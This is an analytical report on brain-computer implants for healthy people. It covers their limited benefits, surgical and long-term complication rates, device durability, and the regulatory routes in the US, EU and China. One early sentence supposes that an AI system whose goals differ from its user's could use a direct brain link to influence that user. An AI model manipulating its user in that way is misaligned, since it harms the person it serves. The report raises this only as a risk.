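The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that people don't need a cable in the brain to use the internet, because the eye already sends the brain millions of bits per second and the visual cortex is specialised to interpret them. Sending more data would barely speed up thinking unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which is most of the brain. Anyone who could build a replacement for all of that would have a human-level AI, which they could run on an ordinary computer without surgery.

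Cochlear implants show that brains can adapt to new kinds of input. They stimulate the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, and many of the more than one million people who have received one learned to understand speech from a signal that at first sounded like noise. But these users learned to hear at normal speed, and nobody has shown that extra input makes a person reason faster.

Bostrom's objection has become stronger since 2014, because people can now talk to AI systems and show them what they see through a phone or smart glasses. Vance's *The Merge* describes Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, as someone who would have AI "fused right into his brain". But the implant lets Arbaugh move a cursor, so he uses a chatbot through a screen, as everyone else does. The implant has changed his life, because he could previously control a computer only with a stick in his mouth.

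A faster link would also not ensure that an AI system's goals match its user's. A slow link is enough to direct a system that shares the user's goals, while a direct connection to the brain would give a system with different goals a new way to influence the user.

### Where a healthy person might still gain

Silent speech has the clearest appeal. Harrell used to make sounds when he tried to speak, but later switched to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. In tests by Card and colleagues, he reached 49.7 words per minute with 96.5% accuracy when mouthing, compared with 30.6 words per minute and more than 99% accuracy when using his voice. A healthy person who could do the same would write privately, with their hands free, at about the speed of an average typist.

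Daily use is harder than a test. Harrell rated 53% of his sentences at home as completely correct straight away, corrected another 13% and accepted 26% as mostly correct. Setting up the wired system took about 20 minutes a day. A wireless implant would remove that step, but it would also have to compete with devices that need no surgery. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented AlterEgo, a headset that picks up faint muscle signals from the face and jaw when a person silently forms words. It recognised a small vocabulary with a median accuracy of 92%.

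Hands-free control could help someone whose hands are busy, such as a surgeon or a pilot. Voice commands already provide much of this, except in places that are noisy or have to be quiet. A harder test for an implant is whether people can use it while doing something else. In 2020 Sergey Stavisky and colleagues found that two paralysed people could control a cursor through their implants while talking, with little loss of performance. In 2018 Christian Peñaloza and Shuichi Nishio asked 15 healthy people to control a robotic third arm through EEG while balancing a ball on a board with their own hands. About half of them did both well.

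A healthy user's movements could also make an implant less accurate, because the motor cortex is active whenever they move. Paralysed users rarely have this problem, so trials with them provide little evidence of how well a decoder would distinguish commands meant for a computer from those meant for the hand.

One of the GAO's examples is drone control. In 2018 DARPA announced that a paralysed volunteer had used an implant to steer three simulated aircraft at once. A modern drone can keep itself stable and follow a route, so its operator mostly has to choose targets and approve actions. Those decisions take little information to send, so an implant would be little better than a voice command or a button.

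Reaction time is where a direct link has a physical advantage. A command takes about 20 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the hand, and the muscle needs roughly another 50 to move a finger far enough to press a key. An implant could skip both delays but would add its own:

time saved ≈ 20 + 50 − decoder delay

Paradromics measured delays of 11 and 56 milliseconds in sheep, which would make the saving about 59 or 14 milliseconds. A typical reaction to something on a screen takes 200 to 250 milliseconds, and most of that is the brain seeing and deciding. A saving of 59 milliseconds would matter to a professional gamer, if tournaments allowed implants. But a wristband also avoids the muscle's delay, so with equally fast software it would be only about 20 milliseconds slower than the implant.

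A decoder could save more time by acting on signals that come before the command to move. In 2011 Stefan Haufe and colleagues recorded EEG and muscle signals from 18 people in a driving simulator. They could detect an emergency stop about 130 milliseconds before the driver pressed the brake. At 100 kilometres per hour, braking that much earlier would shorten the stopping distance by more than 3.5 metres. It would also raise the risk of braking when the driver did not intend to. Many new cars already brake automatically when their sensors detect an obstacle.

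## Could implants become safe and durable enough for healthy people?

A healthy person has little to gain from today's implants, so the operation would have to carry very little risk and the device would have to last many years. Almost all the evidence on both points comes from ill or paralysed people.

### What can go wrong

Some harms appear within days of surgery. An electrode or catheter can tear a blood vessel, and the bleeding can damage the brain. Bacteria can get in through the wound, and injured cortex can set off a seizure. A patient who stops taking blood thinners for the operation can develop a clot.

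Other problems take months or years to appear. Support cells in the brain wrap an electrode in scar tissue, which separates it from the neurons. Spikes fade so quickly with distance that a layer 28 micrometres thick would remove almost two thirds of the signal. The brain also moves inside the skull, so electrodes can work loose. Wires break, batteries wear out, and a repair may need another operation. The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, October 2026) describes a study of 980 electrodes that surgeons had removed from three people after 956 to 2,130 days. The study found damage to the coatings, insulation, shafts and tips.

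### Complication rates for each type of implant

The longest safety record for implants that decode brain signals comes from BrainGate. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) reports every medical problem among the 14 people who received BrainGate's arrays between 2004 and 2021 and had them for an average of 872 days. The researchers linked 68 of the 342 problems to the device or the operation, and six of the 68 were serious. About half of the 68 were skin problems around the wound or the socket on the head, many of which a wireless implant under closed skin would avoid. Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the device, and nobody had an infection inside the skull.

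Two participants, both with earlier brain injuries, had seizures four days after surgery. One had received no preventive medicine and the other had missed two doses, so the trial now gives everyone a week of the medicine. A third participant had a prolonged, dangerous seizure more than 18 months after his operation, and his doctors never found the cause.

Surgeons removed arrays from five people, and this was not always simple. One array came out with a piece of membrane and cortex about 5 mm across. In another person, the surgeon judged it unsafe to pull out the full length of the wires. Neither person had symptoms afterwards, but all the participants were severely paralysed, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a slight further loss of movement. A healthy buyer might well notice such a loss, because the arrays sit in the part of the brain that controls the hand.

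A clot in the vein is one of the main risks of Synchron's implant. Four people received the device in its Australian trial, SWITCH. Xing and colleagues report that after 12 months none had a blocked vein, and the end of the device had moved by an average of 0.45 mm. The eight side effects, mainly bruising and anaemia, were all mild. The participants took two anti-clotting drugs for three months and aspirin until the end of the year. These drugs make bleeding more likely, a drawback for someone who would otherwise take no medicine.

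None of the six participants in the American trial, COMMAND, had a device-related serious event in the brain or blood vessels within a year, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. MedTech Dive describes the trial's formal test as the absence of device-related death or disability, which is a less strict standard.

The table also includes figures for surface electrodes, from the review *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, and for two stimulating implants that Rubin and colleagues cite for comparison.

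| Implant | People | Follow-up | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, needles in the cortex | 14 | 33 person-years in total | 68 device-related events, 6 of them serious |
| Synchron, in a vein (both trials) | 10 | 12 months each | No device-related death or permanent disability |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | Several studies | Varies | Infection 1–3%, bleeding with symptoms 0–4%, permanent damage under 1% |
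| Deep brain stimulation for tremor | 1,714 | Varies | Infection 3.4%, bleeding 2.4%, seizures 2.3% |
| Epilepsy implant | 230 | 9 years | Infection at the implant site 12.1%, bleeding 2.7% |
| Neuralink N1 | More than 30 | Up to 34 months | No comparable published figures |

Neuralink's published evidence covers only part of its experience with implants. If everyone has kept the implant, its participants have accumulated roughly 33 person-years, about the same as BrainGate's total in 2021. This estimate uses ElonX's tally for 2024 and 2025, assumes a dozen operations spread over 2026, and takes dates from UCLH's *Seven GB-PRIME patients now participating in Neuralink trial* (2026), which places all seven British operations between October and December 2025. PYMNTS reported that by October 2025 the company had submitted a paper to a journal on its first three patients, including safety data.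 According to the blog Live in the Future, the company had released no detailed data on complications for patients 3 to 21.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Xing and colleagues did not pool the complication rates because the studies use different denominators. BrainGate reports events per day of implantation, Synchron reports events in a group of people over a year, and a study of stimulation in the sensory cortex also counts electrical pulses. That study recorded 53 unwanted sensations that outlasted the stimulation, in five people over 27 implant-years. The rate sounds far more reassuring as one in every 23,000 stimulation trials than as about two per person per year.

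BrainGate's results have the same problem. Six serious events in 12,203 days is about 0.5 per 1,000 days, which suggests that a user would go more than five years between serious events. But several of the worst events happened in the first week after surgery, so a longer study would report a lower daily rate even if the operation were no safer. The rate per person was 43 serious events per 100 participants, though the share of people affected may be lower because one person can have more than one event.

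Research groups also publish many papers about the same few people. One review that Xing and colleagues cite found 165 papers on 67 participants in long-term trials, while a review with looser criteria counted 214 patients. Participants' risks also differ by condition, for example between ALS and epilepsy.

Small trials also leave room for harms that nobody has yet seen. If a complication has not occurred in n people, the highest rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

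p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

None of BrainGate's 14 participants had a brain infection, but in a group that small the true rate could still be as high as 19% (the 95% upper confidence limit). None of Synchron's ten participants died or became permanently disabled because of the device, and the same limit for them is 26%. The true rates are probably much lower, but the trials are too small to show that. To show that a harm affects fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 people without a single case, which is around 20 times the number of people who have ever had a decoding implant.

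### The retraction of Neuralink's threads

In January 2024, a robot placed the 64 threads of Neuralink's implant in the motor cortex of its first participant, Noland Arbaugh. In the following weeks, some of the threads slid out of the brain tissue, and his control of a computer cursor got worse.

Neuralink made the thread retraction public in May, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, according to Newsio (2024). It did not say how many threads had moved. Live in the Future puts the loss at 85% of the electrodes, which matches press reports at the time. Neuralink considered removing the implant but instead modified the recording algorithm, improved the way it translated signals into cursor movement, and redesigned the interface. Arbaugh's speed then rose above its earlier level, and he set his record of 8 bits per second after the retraction.

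Neuralink attributed the retraction to the brain moving more than expected. For the second participant, it took steps to limit that movement during surgery and to reduce the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. It reported no retraction in that patient.

The retraction did not injure Arbaugh, and it showed that software can make up for a large loss of electrodes when the task is moving a cursor. A speech decoder needs more electrodes and would probably lose more performance. The fault appeared in the first person to receive the device, after years of animal tests. Reuters reported that Neuralink knew from those tests that threads might retract but judged the risk too low to justify a redesign.

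### Synchron's pause

On 12 November 2026 WIRED reported that Synchron had stopped enrolling patients in the trial of its second-generation device in the United States, Australia and Canada. According to *融资3.45亿美元后，最“微创”的脑机Synchron卡在引线上* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, the problem is the performance of the lead, the cable between the electrodes in a vein in the brain and the electronics in the chest. Synchron said that it had found no safety problem and that the FDA had not asked for the pause. The company is also cutting staff, shrinking its Brooklyn operation and expanding its engineering team in San Diego.

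The lead runs down the jugular vein and out under the skin below the collarbone, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, so it has to bend whenever the person turns their neck. Medical Tubing + Extrusion, drawing on a 2023 interview with the engineer who later became Synchron's chief technology officer, reported that the company believed its lead had solved the connection problem.

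The second-generation implant has fewer electrodes and sends its data by Bluetooth, so users no longer need a cable from the chest to a computer. Results from the ten people with the first version, one of whom has used it for more than five years, are therefore only partial evidence about the new one. Clinical Trials Finder's *Functional Outcomes and Control Using Synchron BCI* lists a March 2026 start and ten planned participants for the Canadian part of the trial, so the fault came to light within eight months of that start.

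Replacing a faulty lead could be difficult. In sheep, tissue from the vessel wall grew over the device. Xing and colleagues note that a year of data from four people is not enough to tell whether doctors could remove it later. A patient might have to keep a broken implant for life, which would be harder to accept for someone who had no medical need for it.

### Do many implants fail after the first year?

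NSCEB's staff paper gives two versions of its claim about how soon implants fail. On one page, many implants "tend to fail after the first year", and on the next, mechanical failures cause many to fail "within their first year". The second version is stronger and easier to test, since the first would be true of almost any device that eventually wears out.

In 2013 James Barrese and colleagues reported on 78 electrode arrays implanted in 27 monkeys. Most of the failures happened within a year, and faulty connectors were the most common cause.

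Human implants have lasted longer. All 12 BrainGate participants who stayed in the trial for more than a year kept their device through that year, and the other two died of ALS. Eight people took part for between two and more than five years. These results cover everyone who received the implant, so they are better evidence than a single success story. However, an implant that stays in place may not keep working. One participant lost most of the signals when wires inside the socket failed, and a repair restored only some of the signals.

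Surface electrodes have lasted longer. One person with a spinal cord injury was still using a surface system at home after five years, and the participant described by Vansteensel and colleagues used hers for seven. Xing and colleagues also report that stimulation through electrodes in the cortex still produced touch sensations in one person after ten years, although the current needed rose by an average of 3.67 microamperes a year across the five participants. Paradromics (2026) reports more than four years of stable recordings, but only in two sheep.

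The claim is therefore wrong for people if it means failure within a year. For a healthy buyer, however, even ten years is short. Someone who got an implant at 30 and replaced it every ten years would have had five operations by the age of 70. If each had the 2.4% bleeding rate of deep brain stimulation, the chance of at least one bleed would be:

1 − (1 − 0.024)⁵ ≈ 11%

Replacing only a battery in the chest would carry far less risk, but Neuralink's battery is in the same capsule as the electronics and threads.

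### A million healthy buyers

Deep brain stimulation is the best basis for estimating the harm from mass use, because thousands of patients have had it. The rates for infection, bleeding and seizures come from the 1,714 patients in the table above. The rate of lasting harm comes from a 2007 study by Jürgen Voges and colleagues, which covered the first 30 days after surgery in 1,183 German patients.

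Cosmetic surgery is a useful comparison because healthy people choose and pay for it. In 2015 Julian Winocour and colleagues used American insurance data to count major complications after 25,478 tummy tucks and a larger number of other cosmetic operations.

| Operation | Complication | Rate | Cases per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep brain stimulation | Infection | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Deep brain stimulation | Bleeding in or around the brain | 2.4% | 24,000 |
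| Deep brain stimulation | Seizure | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| Deep brain stimulation | Lasting harm | 1% | 10,000 |
| Tummy tuck | Any major complication | 4.0% | 40,000 |
| Other cosmetic surgery | Any major complication | 1.4% | 14,000 |

If no patient had more than one of the three main complications, 81,000 patients in a million would have one. That is about twice the rate for tummy tucks and almost six times the rate for other cosmetic surgery. The harms can also be more serious. A surgeon can drain blood from under the skin of the abdomen, but bleeding in the brain can leave a person unable to speak or use an arm.

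The estimate is probably too high for young, healthy buyers of a cortical implant. Patients with tremor or Parkinson's disease are mostly older, and their leads go several centimetres into the brain, while a cortical implant goes only a few millimetres. Even if the rate of lasting harm were ten times lower, a million operations would still cause lasting harm to 1,000 people. Mass sales could also raise the rate, because hospitals with little experience would have to do many of the operations.

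### Routes to safer surgery

**Surgical robots.** A robot can place threads too thin and flexible for a surgeon's hand and steer them around visible blood vessels. It could also reduce differences between hospitals. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* gives bleeding rates of 0 to 4% for surface electrodes and attributes part of that range to the surgical team's experience. But nobody has published a trial comparing complications with and without a robot, and a robot placed the threads that retracted from Arbaugh's brain.

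**Threads through the dura.** When he announced automated surgery at the end of 2025, Musk wrote that Neuralink's threads would go through the dura without removing it. Leaving this membrane closed would keep in the fluid around the brain, help keep out bacteria, and perhaps limit the movement that pulled out Arbaugh's threads. But the dura is hard to see through, which could make it harder for the robot to avoid blood vessels underneath. Neuralink has not published complication figures from a series of patients, which would show whether the benefits outweigh this risk.

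Synchron, which implants its device inside a blood vessel, has the strongest human evidence of a gentler operation. Placing the device took a median of 20 minutes. The remaining problems are the lead, the medicines and the long-term condition of the vein. According to Huxiu, a 2025 analysis of all ten recipients linked signal strength to how much of the brain's main movement area the electrodes covered, and that coverage depends largely on the recipient's veins.

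**Grafted neurons.** Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes an implant made of living cells, for which Neuralink received a patent on 17 November 2026. Surgeons would lay neurons grown in a dish on the surface of the cortex, without putting anything sharp into the brain. The neurons would then send fibres down and connect with the brain. A camera would record the activity of the grafted cells, and a light would switch them on.

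So far the evidence comes from mice. In the patent's experiments, 11 mice learned to control a tone with the activity of grafted cells, and as a group they did better than chance by the third day. Sending information into the brain was harder, and only three of seven mice learned to respond to it. Science Corporation, founded by two of the patent's inventors, put about 90,000 neurons into tiny wells on a glass plate. After three weeks, about half the wells still held labelled neurons. The company hopes to test a device of this kind in a person by about March 2028.

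The recipient's immune system could attack the grafted cells, the cells could grow where they should not, and the method depends on changing their genes. Grafts would avoid the damage electrodes cause, but surgeons would still have to open the skull, so the other risks of the operation would remain.

### Could AI shorten the path?

AI can already make an implant useful for longer. Neuralink's new software compensated for the lost threads, and a better decoder could do the same for electrodes whose signals fade with age. Huxiu argues, however, that no model can make up for a signal the electrodes never captured. Whether software can compensate for lost signal depends on the task.

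AI could also speed up engineering. NSCEB's staff propose a digital model of neural circuits that would predict how brain tissue behaves and guide the choice of coatings, materials and batteries. Engineers can test some of these parts faster than real time without any AI. In a common rule of thumb, each 10 °C of extra heat doubles the speed of chemical ageing:

equivalent time = test time × 2^((T − 37) / 10)

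Fifteen months in salt water at 67 °C would correspond to ten years in the body. This accelerated test works for insulation, but living tissue cannot survive at that temperature, so researchers cannot speed up scarring or the slow narrowing of a vein in the same way.

Suppose that designing and testing an implant takes D years, that AI makes this work s times faster, and that the device then needs F years of follow-up:

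total time = D / s + F

If development (D) takes 6 years and follow-up (F) takes 10, making development ten times faster cuts the total from 16 years to 10.6. If two years of follow-up are enough, it cuts the total from 8 years to 2.6. How much AI helps therefore depends mostly on how much follow-up regulators and buyers demand.

The argument for accepting a short follow-up is that many harms of surgery appear quickly. In BrainGate, one participant had a clot in the lungs on day three, and postoperative seizures occurred on day four. A company that operated on 3,000 people in a year could measure such risks well by the end of that year, and AI could help by monitoring patients' recordings for signs of trouble.

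Trials might not reveal an implant's rare, delayed harms. In 2011, when millions of women already had breast implants, the FDA reported a possible link between the implants and a rare lymphoma. The lymphoma typically appears eight to ten years after surgery, so even a very large one-year trial would have missed almost every case.

An early warning sign of harm could in principle shorten the wait for long-term safety data. Xing and colleagues discuss two proteins that leak into the blood after brain injury, GFAP and UCH-L1, but neither has a validated threshold for people with implants. AI might find a better marker in the data, but researchers would still need people who have had implants for ten years to check that it predicts harm at ten years. Faster engineering could make this harder, because some of the follow-up has to start again after each major redesign, as it did when Synchron redesigned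 its lead.

The current trials will provide some of the missing years of data. According to a copy of Neuralink's registry entry posted on Syfrah, the company's first American trial will record complications for up to 72 months and is due to end in January 2031. Michigan Medicine says that Paradromics' first participant will also have six years of follow-up, which would last until 2032.

Ten-year results will be scarce relative to the number of operations because Neuralink's pivotal trial is for people with ALS, most of whom die within five years of their first symptoms. Long-term results will have to come mainly from people with spinal cord injuries, such as Arbaugh, who will have had his implant for ten years in January 2034 if he keeps it.

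## What would regulators have to decide?

A regulator would have to decide whether the device rules cover an implant with no medical purpose and, if they do, how to weigh the risk of brain surgery against a non-medical benefit. Long-term results from patients will help show how safe and durable implants are, but they won't settle whether a company may sell one to healthy people.

### When an implant counts as a device

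A company probably couldn't avoid the FDA by dropping all medical claims. Under US law, a device is a product for diagnosing or treating disease, or one "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". A stimulator that sharpens attention fits the second part. An implant that only records is less clear, because its maker could argue that it picks up signals without changing anything. The FDA could reply that the implant gives the brain a new way to act on the world. GAO writes only that the agency reviews neural implants that meet the definition. A company would have little reason to dispute the FDA's authority, since few hospitals would put an unapproved product into a healthy person's brain.

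Makers of EEG headbands avoid review if, as CFG notes, they make no medical claims. In the United States, this is largely because of a 2016 FDA policy not to enforce the device rules against low-risk products for general wellness, which may include claims about concentration or problem-solving. Invasive or implanted products do not count as low-risk. The policy also excluded stimulators that claim to improve memory, because of the risks of electrical stimulation. A new version in January 2026 gave makers of wearable sensors more freedom, for example to estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes, but it still excludes implants.

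A new type of device goes into class III, the highest-risk class, unless the FDA agrees that its risk is low or moderate. The FDA is very unlikely to agree to that for permanent electrodes in the brain, so the maker would need premarket approval, with clinical evidence for the particular use it wants to market.

### What could count as a benefit

By law, the FDA weighs "any probable benefit to health" against the probable risk of injury or illness. Its regulations also require a device to give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. These standards suit patients better than healthy customers, for whom sending a message without moving their hands may be useful but isn't obviously a health benefit.

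The FDA is still working out how to measure benefit in patients. RegDesk describes the agency's guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces as non-binding advice on early consultations and trial applications. The guidance's title mentions only patients with paralysis or amputation.

In September 2024 the FDA and the National Institutes of Health held a workshop on outcome measures. Leigh Hochberg, who leads the BrainGate trial, said there that researchers can measure the signal from the electrodes, the output of the decoder or the resulting action (FDA, 2024). He suggested that the outcomes that matter in the end are how people feel, how they function and how long they survive. He also wanted a threshold for the smallest clinically relevant difference and a measure of what the implant itself contributes.

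These standards are hard to apply to healthy users, who have no lost ability to restore. When a language model supplies part of the text, it is also hard to isolate the implant's contribution, because a healthy person could use the same model with a keyboard. The fairest test would compare the implant with a keyboard, a voice command or a wristband, most of which are faster than implants today.

Agreeing on a measure can take longer than companies expect. Medtech Insight's *Synchron Announces Positive Results From Stentrode BCI Study, Plans For Pivotal Study* reported in 2024 that Synchron hoped to start a pivotal trial early in 2025 but was still discussing with the FDA which results the trial would measure. Neuralink's LINK got permission almost two years after Synchron's target date. GAO expects that similar implants could get through review faster once developers and reviewers agree on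 methods. That would mostly help the next implant for paralysis, because an implant for healthy people would need a different measure.

### Can the FDA judge enhancement at all?

In *Who, If Not the FDA, Should Regulate Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Devices?* (2021), Binkley, Politz and Green, the ethicists whose doubts GAO reports, accept that the FDA can count infections or measure a change in a test score. They doubt that it can judge what the change is worth. A young engineer might prize a small gain in cognition, while a person with ALS who rejects the stigma of disability might care little about better motor skills. Some risks are also hard to quantify, such as the psychological effect of losing an enhancement when a surgeon removes the device. The ethicists want Congress to create a new body to make these judgements.

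However, the FDA has already approved class III devices for people with no medical need, or with a problem that glasses would solve.

| Device and year of first approval | Who uses it | How trials measured the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Laser for short sight, 1995 | People who could wear glasses | Eyesight without glasses |
| Hyaluronic acid wrinkle filler, 2003 | People who want smoother skin | Ratings of wrinkle severity |
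| Silicone breast implant for enlargement, 2006 | Women who want larger breasts | Breast size, satisfaction and quality of life |

Breast implants are the closest precedent, because they require surgery and the FDA treated patients and healthy women differently. In 1992 it decided that the makers of silicone implants had not shown them to be safe. Women who needed reconstruction after cancer surgery could still get them through clinical studies, but only a limited number of women who wanted enlargement could. The agency approved silicone implants for both groups in 2006 and required each maker to follow about 40,000 women for ten years. By 2011 one company had three-year data on only about a fifth of its participants. Healthy brain implant users might be just as hard to keep in a study.

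The FDA also has a way of dealing with differences in what people value, which is to ask them. In 2015 it approved Maestro, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals in the vagus nerve. The device had missed its main target for weight loss in the trial. In its decision the agency took into account a survey of people with obesity, which it had sponsored, about how much risk they would accept for a given loss of weight. The same approach could work for enhancement:

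highest acceptable risk = value of the gain / loss from the harm

A person might rate their present quality of life at 100 and expect lasting brain damage to lower it by 30 and silent typing to raise it by 0.3. That person should accept at most a 1% risk of the damage, which is about the rate of lasting harm from deep brain stimulation. Someone who expects silent typing to add only 0.03 should accept at most a 0.1% risk. These numbers differ between people, as Binkley and colleagues point out, but the FDA could approve the device for buyers who understand the risk, as it did with breast implants.

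Their argument about society is stronger. They worry about a split between "enhanced" and "standard" human beings, and the FDA's test doesn't cover harm to people who don't have the device. According to Tech Policy Press' *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development similarly argues that existing systems were built to evaluate medical devices, not the wider effects of BCIs on society. GAO suggests a temporary commission that would propose ethical standards and ways to oversee them.

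Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that doctors do not yet use brain implants widely enough to justify legislation. In the same article, the neuroethicist Judy Illes favored letting the professions regulate themselves.

The ethicists' objection does not prevent the FDA from approving an enhancement implant under current law. It is a reason for Congress to change the law, but Congress has not done so.

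Binkley and colleagues also note that almost any implant can have some medical claim, "however thin". For instance, a company could avoid the word "enhancement" by seeking approval for people with slightly below-average memory, but it would still have to show that the benefit outweighs the risk of surgery.

### What a surgeon could do after a medical approval

Once the FDA approves an implant for patients, US law protects doctors' freedom to use it on a patient "for any condition or disease". A healthy customer has no condition or disease to treat, so lawyers could dispute whether the protection covers enhancement. Doctors have used an approved medical product for enhancement before. The FDA approved Botox, a drug, for eye muscle disorders in 1989, and many doctors were using it on wrinkles well before the agency approved that use in 2002.

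In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to ban a particular off-label use of a device that remains legal for other uses. The agency had tried to do this in 2020, when it banned electric shock devices for self-harming or aggressive behaviour, which a school in Massachusetts was using on students with autism and other conditions. A federal appeals court overturned the ban in 2021, ruling two to one that the agency lacked this power. *Ambiguities in Neurotech Regulation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that the ruling could let a BCI approved for severe physical impairment spread to cognitive enhancement without any formal assessment of risks and benefits, and urged Congress to close the gap. Bans are still rare, and the FDA must first show deception or an "unreasonable and substantial risk".

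A company may not promote an approved implant for an unapproved use. The FDA infers the intended use partly from what a company and its representatives say. Under a 2021 rule, a company's knowledge that doctors use its product off-label does not by itself show that the company intends that use. Companies can also share published studies with doctors under certain conditions. Paradromics says it develops interfaces to "restore and enhance" human capabilities, a statement of ambition about a product that isn't yet on sale. If Musk told healthy people to get an approved Neuralink implant, the FDA could treat that as promotion of an unapproved use.

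A surgeon would also need Neuralink's cooperation, because the implant depends on the company's robot, software and support, whereas a doctor can inject Botox without help from its maker. If Neuralink supplied these for a customer it knew to be healthy, it would struggle to argue that the use was entirely the doctor's idea. Hospitals, malpractice insurers and state licensing boards could object too. Deep brain stimulators have been on the American market since 1997, and there is no well-documented case of a surgeon implanting one purely to enhance a healthy person.

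People can also go abroad for an implant. The FDA had stopped allowing the neurologist Phil Kennedy to implant his device in patients. In 2014 Kennedy, who was healthy, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his brain so that he could study his own speech signals. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons removed the electronics within months. Taken literally, the first brain implant in a healthy person has already happened.

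GAO expects that some patients will want to use their implants for augmentation, and they need no new permission to do so. *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026) reports that participants in the company's trial will be able to connect their own laptops, tablets and phones. Once Paradromics completes agreed testing, the FDA will not have to approve each device. Under the trial's rules, a paralysed participant could use the implant to beat healthy opponents at a video game.

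### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers some products that have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and wrinkle fillers. These products also include equipment that stimulates the brain with currents or fields that pass through the skull, such as a stimulation headset for gamers. In December 2022 the European Commission put such non-medical equipment in class III, the same class as pacemakers.

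Implants fit the list less well. The Commission's detailed requirements for brain stimulators mention only methods that work through the skull, such as tDCS. Another entry covers products that surgeons insert to modify the anatomy. An implant that only records brain activity fits neither entry, because it doesn't stimulate the brain and isn't meant to modify the anatomy.

In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between the EEG equipment makers Brain Products and BioSemi, that a system for recording brain signals is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The case concerned an older law, but if the same reasoning applies today, a recording implant for healthy people could fall outside the device rules. General product safety law and national rules on surgery would still apply. The Commission can add products to the list covered by the device rules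 when they resemble medical devices in their features and risks, and it would probably do so before such an implant went on sale.

The test for products on the list differs from the American one. Makers have to show that a product performs as intended, not that it has a clinical benefit, so European reviewers would not have to decide whether faster typing is good for someone's health. The product must also pose no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection for health and safety. A 1% rate of lasting harm would be very hard to defend, because the maker would have no medical benefit to weigh against it.

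### China

Qi (2026), in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, reports that China's regulator announced in June 2026 principles for classifying and naming BCI medical devices. The principles state how the regulator manages invasive and implantable products. They are unlikely to provide a separate route for enhancement, since their titles refer to medical devices. An enhancement implant might still count as a medical device, because the Chinese definition includes products that regulate or support a bodily process.

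China stands out for the speed of its medical approvals. In July 2026 an implant from the Shanghai company NeuroXess, with electrodes on the surface of the cortex, entered a special review programme for innovative devices. Li Xiaojian, the founder of another BCI company, told Qi that the programme bypasses routine procedures for class III devices. Huashan Hospital in Shanghai carried out the first commercial operation with the NEO implant on 13 July, four months after the implant was approved.

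Off-label use in healthy people is less likely to follow quickly. Chinese regulations require hospitals to follow a device's instructions, and NEO's approval is narrow. But national ethics guidelines from 2024 support some exploration of non-medical uses, such as regulating attention or memory, if there is strict regulation and a clear benefit.

### The earliest American dates

LINK determines how soon Neuralink could sell an implant in the United States. Faisal (2026), in *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial*, reports that enrolment is open and that the company expects to add more sites. The earliest approval date is:

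approval = start of trial + E + F + R

E is the time needed to enrol everyone, F is the follow-up time after the last operation (24 months, according to AiSeek) and R is the review time (12 to 18 months, according to NSCEB). Silverman notes that even a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval.

Approval for healthy people would need its own study. The table assumes that each trial takes 12 months to enrol, with LINK starting at the end of 2026. Both trials have 24 months of follow-up in the first two schedules, but in the fastest the FDA accepts 12 months for each.

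| Step | One after another | Healthy study starts when LINK's data are complete | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINK data complete | End of 2029 | End of 2029 | End of 2028 |
| Approval for ALS patients | End of 2030 to mid-2031 | End of 2030 to mid-2031 | End of 2029 to mid-2030 |
| Study in healthy people starts | End of 2030 to mid-2031 | End of 2029 | End of 2028 |
| Data on healthy people complete | End of 2033 to mid-2034 | End of 2032 | End of 2030 |
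| Approval for healthy people | End of 2034 to end of 2035 | End of 2033 to mid-2034 | End of 2031 to mid-2032 |

Even the slowest schedule has optimistic assumptions. It leaves out a small feasibility trial in healthy people, which could add a year or two. The enrolment time also depends on the number of participants, n, and the number of operations a month, r:

E = n / r

To rule out a complication rate above 1%, a study needs about 300 people and no cases of the complication. Enrolling them in 12 months would take 25 operations a month, probably more than Neuralink has performed in all of 2026. At 10 a month, enrolment would take 30 months, delaying approval by a year and a half. The FDA might also want longer follow-up. When it approved silicone breast implants, it had three to four years of data on hundreds of women.

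Several steps can overlap. A company can submit its manufacturing and laboratory data for review while the trial is running, start studying healthy people before the FDA approves the device for patients, and prepare new surgical centres during the review. NSCEB's staff would also like a single ethics committee to review trials with several sites, which would save time at the start. But the last participant's follow-up cannot begin until after the operation, and the FDA cannot finish its review until it has the main results.

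These limits make it very unlikely that regulators will approve an implant for healthy people by the end of 2030, the event in RAND's forecast. If the review takes 12 months, a company would have to apply by the end of 2029. If enrolment and follow-up also take 12 months each, it would have to start its main study in healthy people by the end of 2027, when LINK would probably still be enrolling. No company has announced such a study.

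A healthy volunteer could receive an implant long before the FDA approves the device. Neuralink would need new permission, since Veeva's registry data show that its first American trial does not accept healthy volunteers. But the FDA's test for allowing a trial differs from its test for approval. It weighs the risks against the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study would produce, so it could allow an operation that offers the volunteer very little if the knowledge were important enough. Seo's forecast of a first healthy recipient between late 2028 and late 2029 is therefore legally possible, even if LINK has not finished by then.

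## Would healthy people want an implant, and who would pay?

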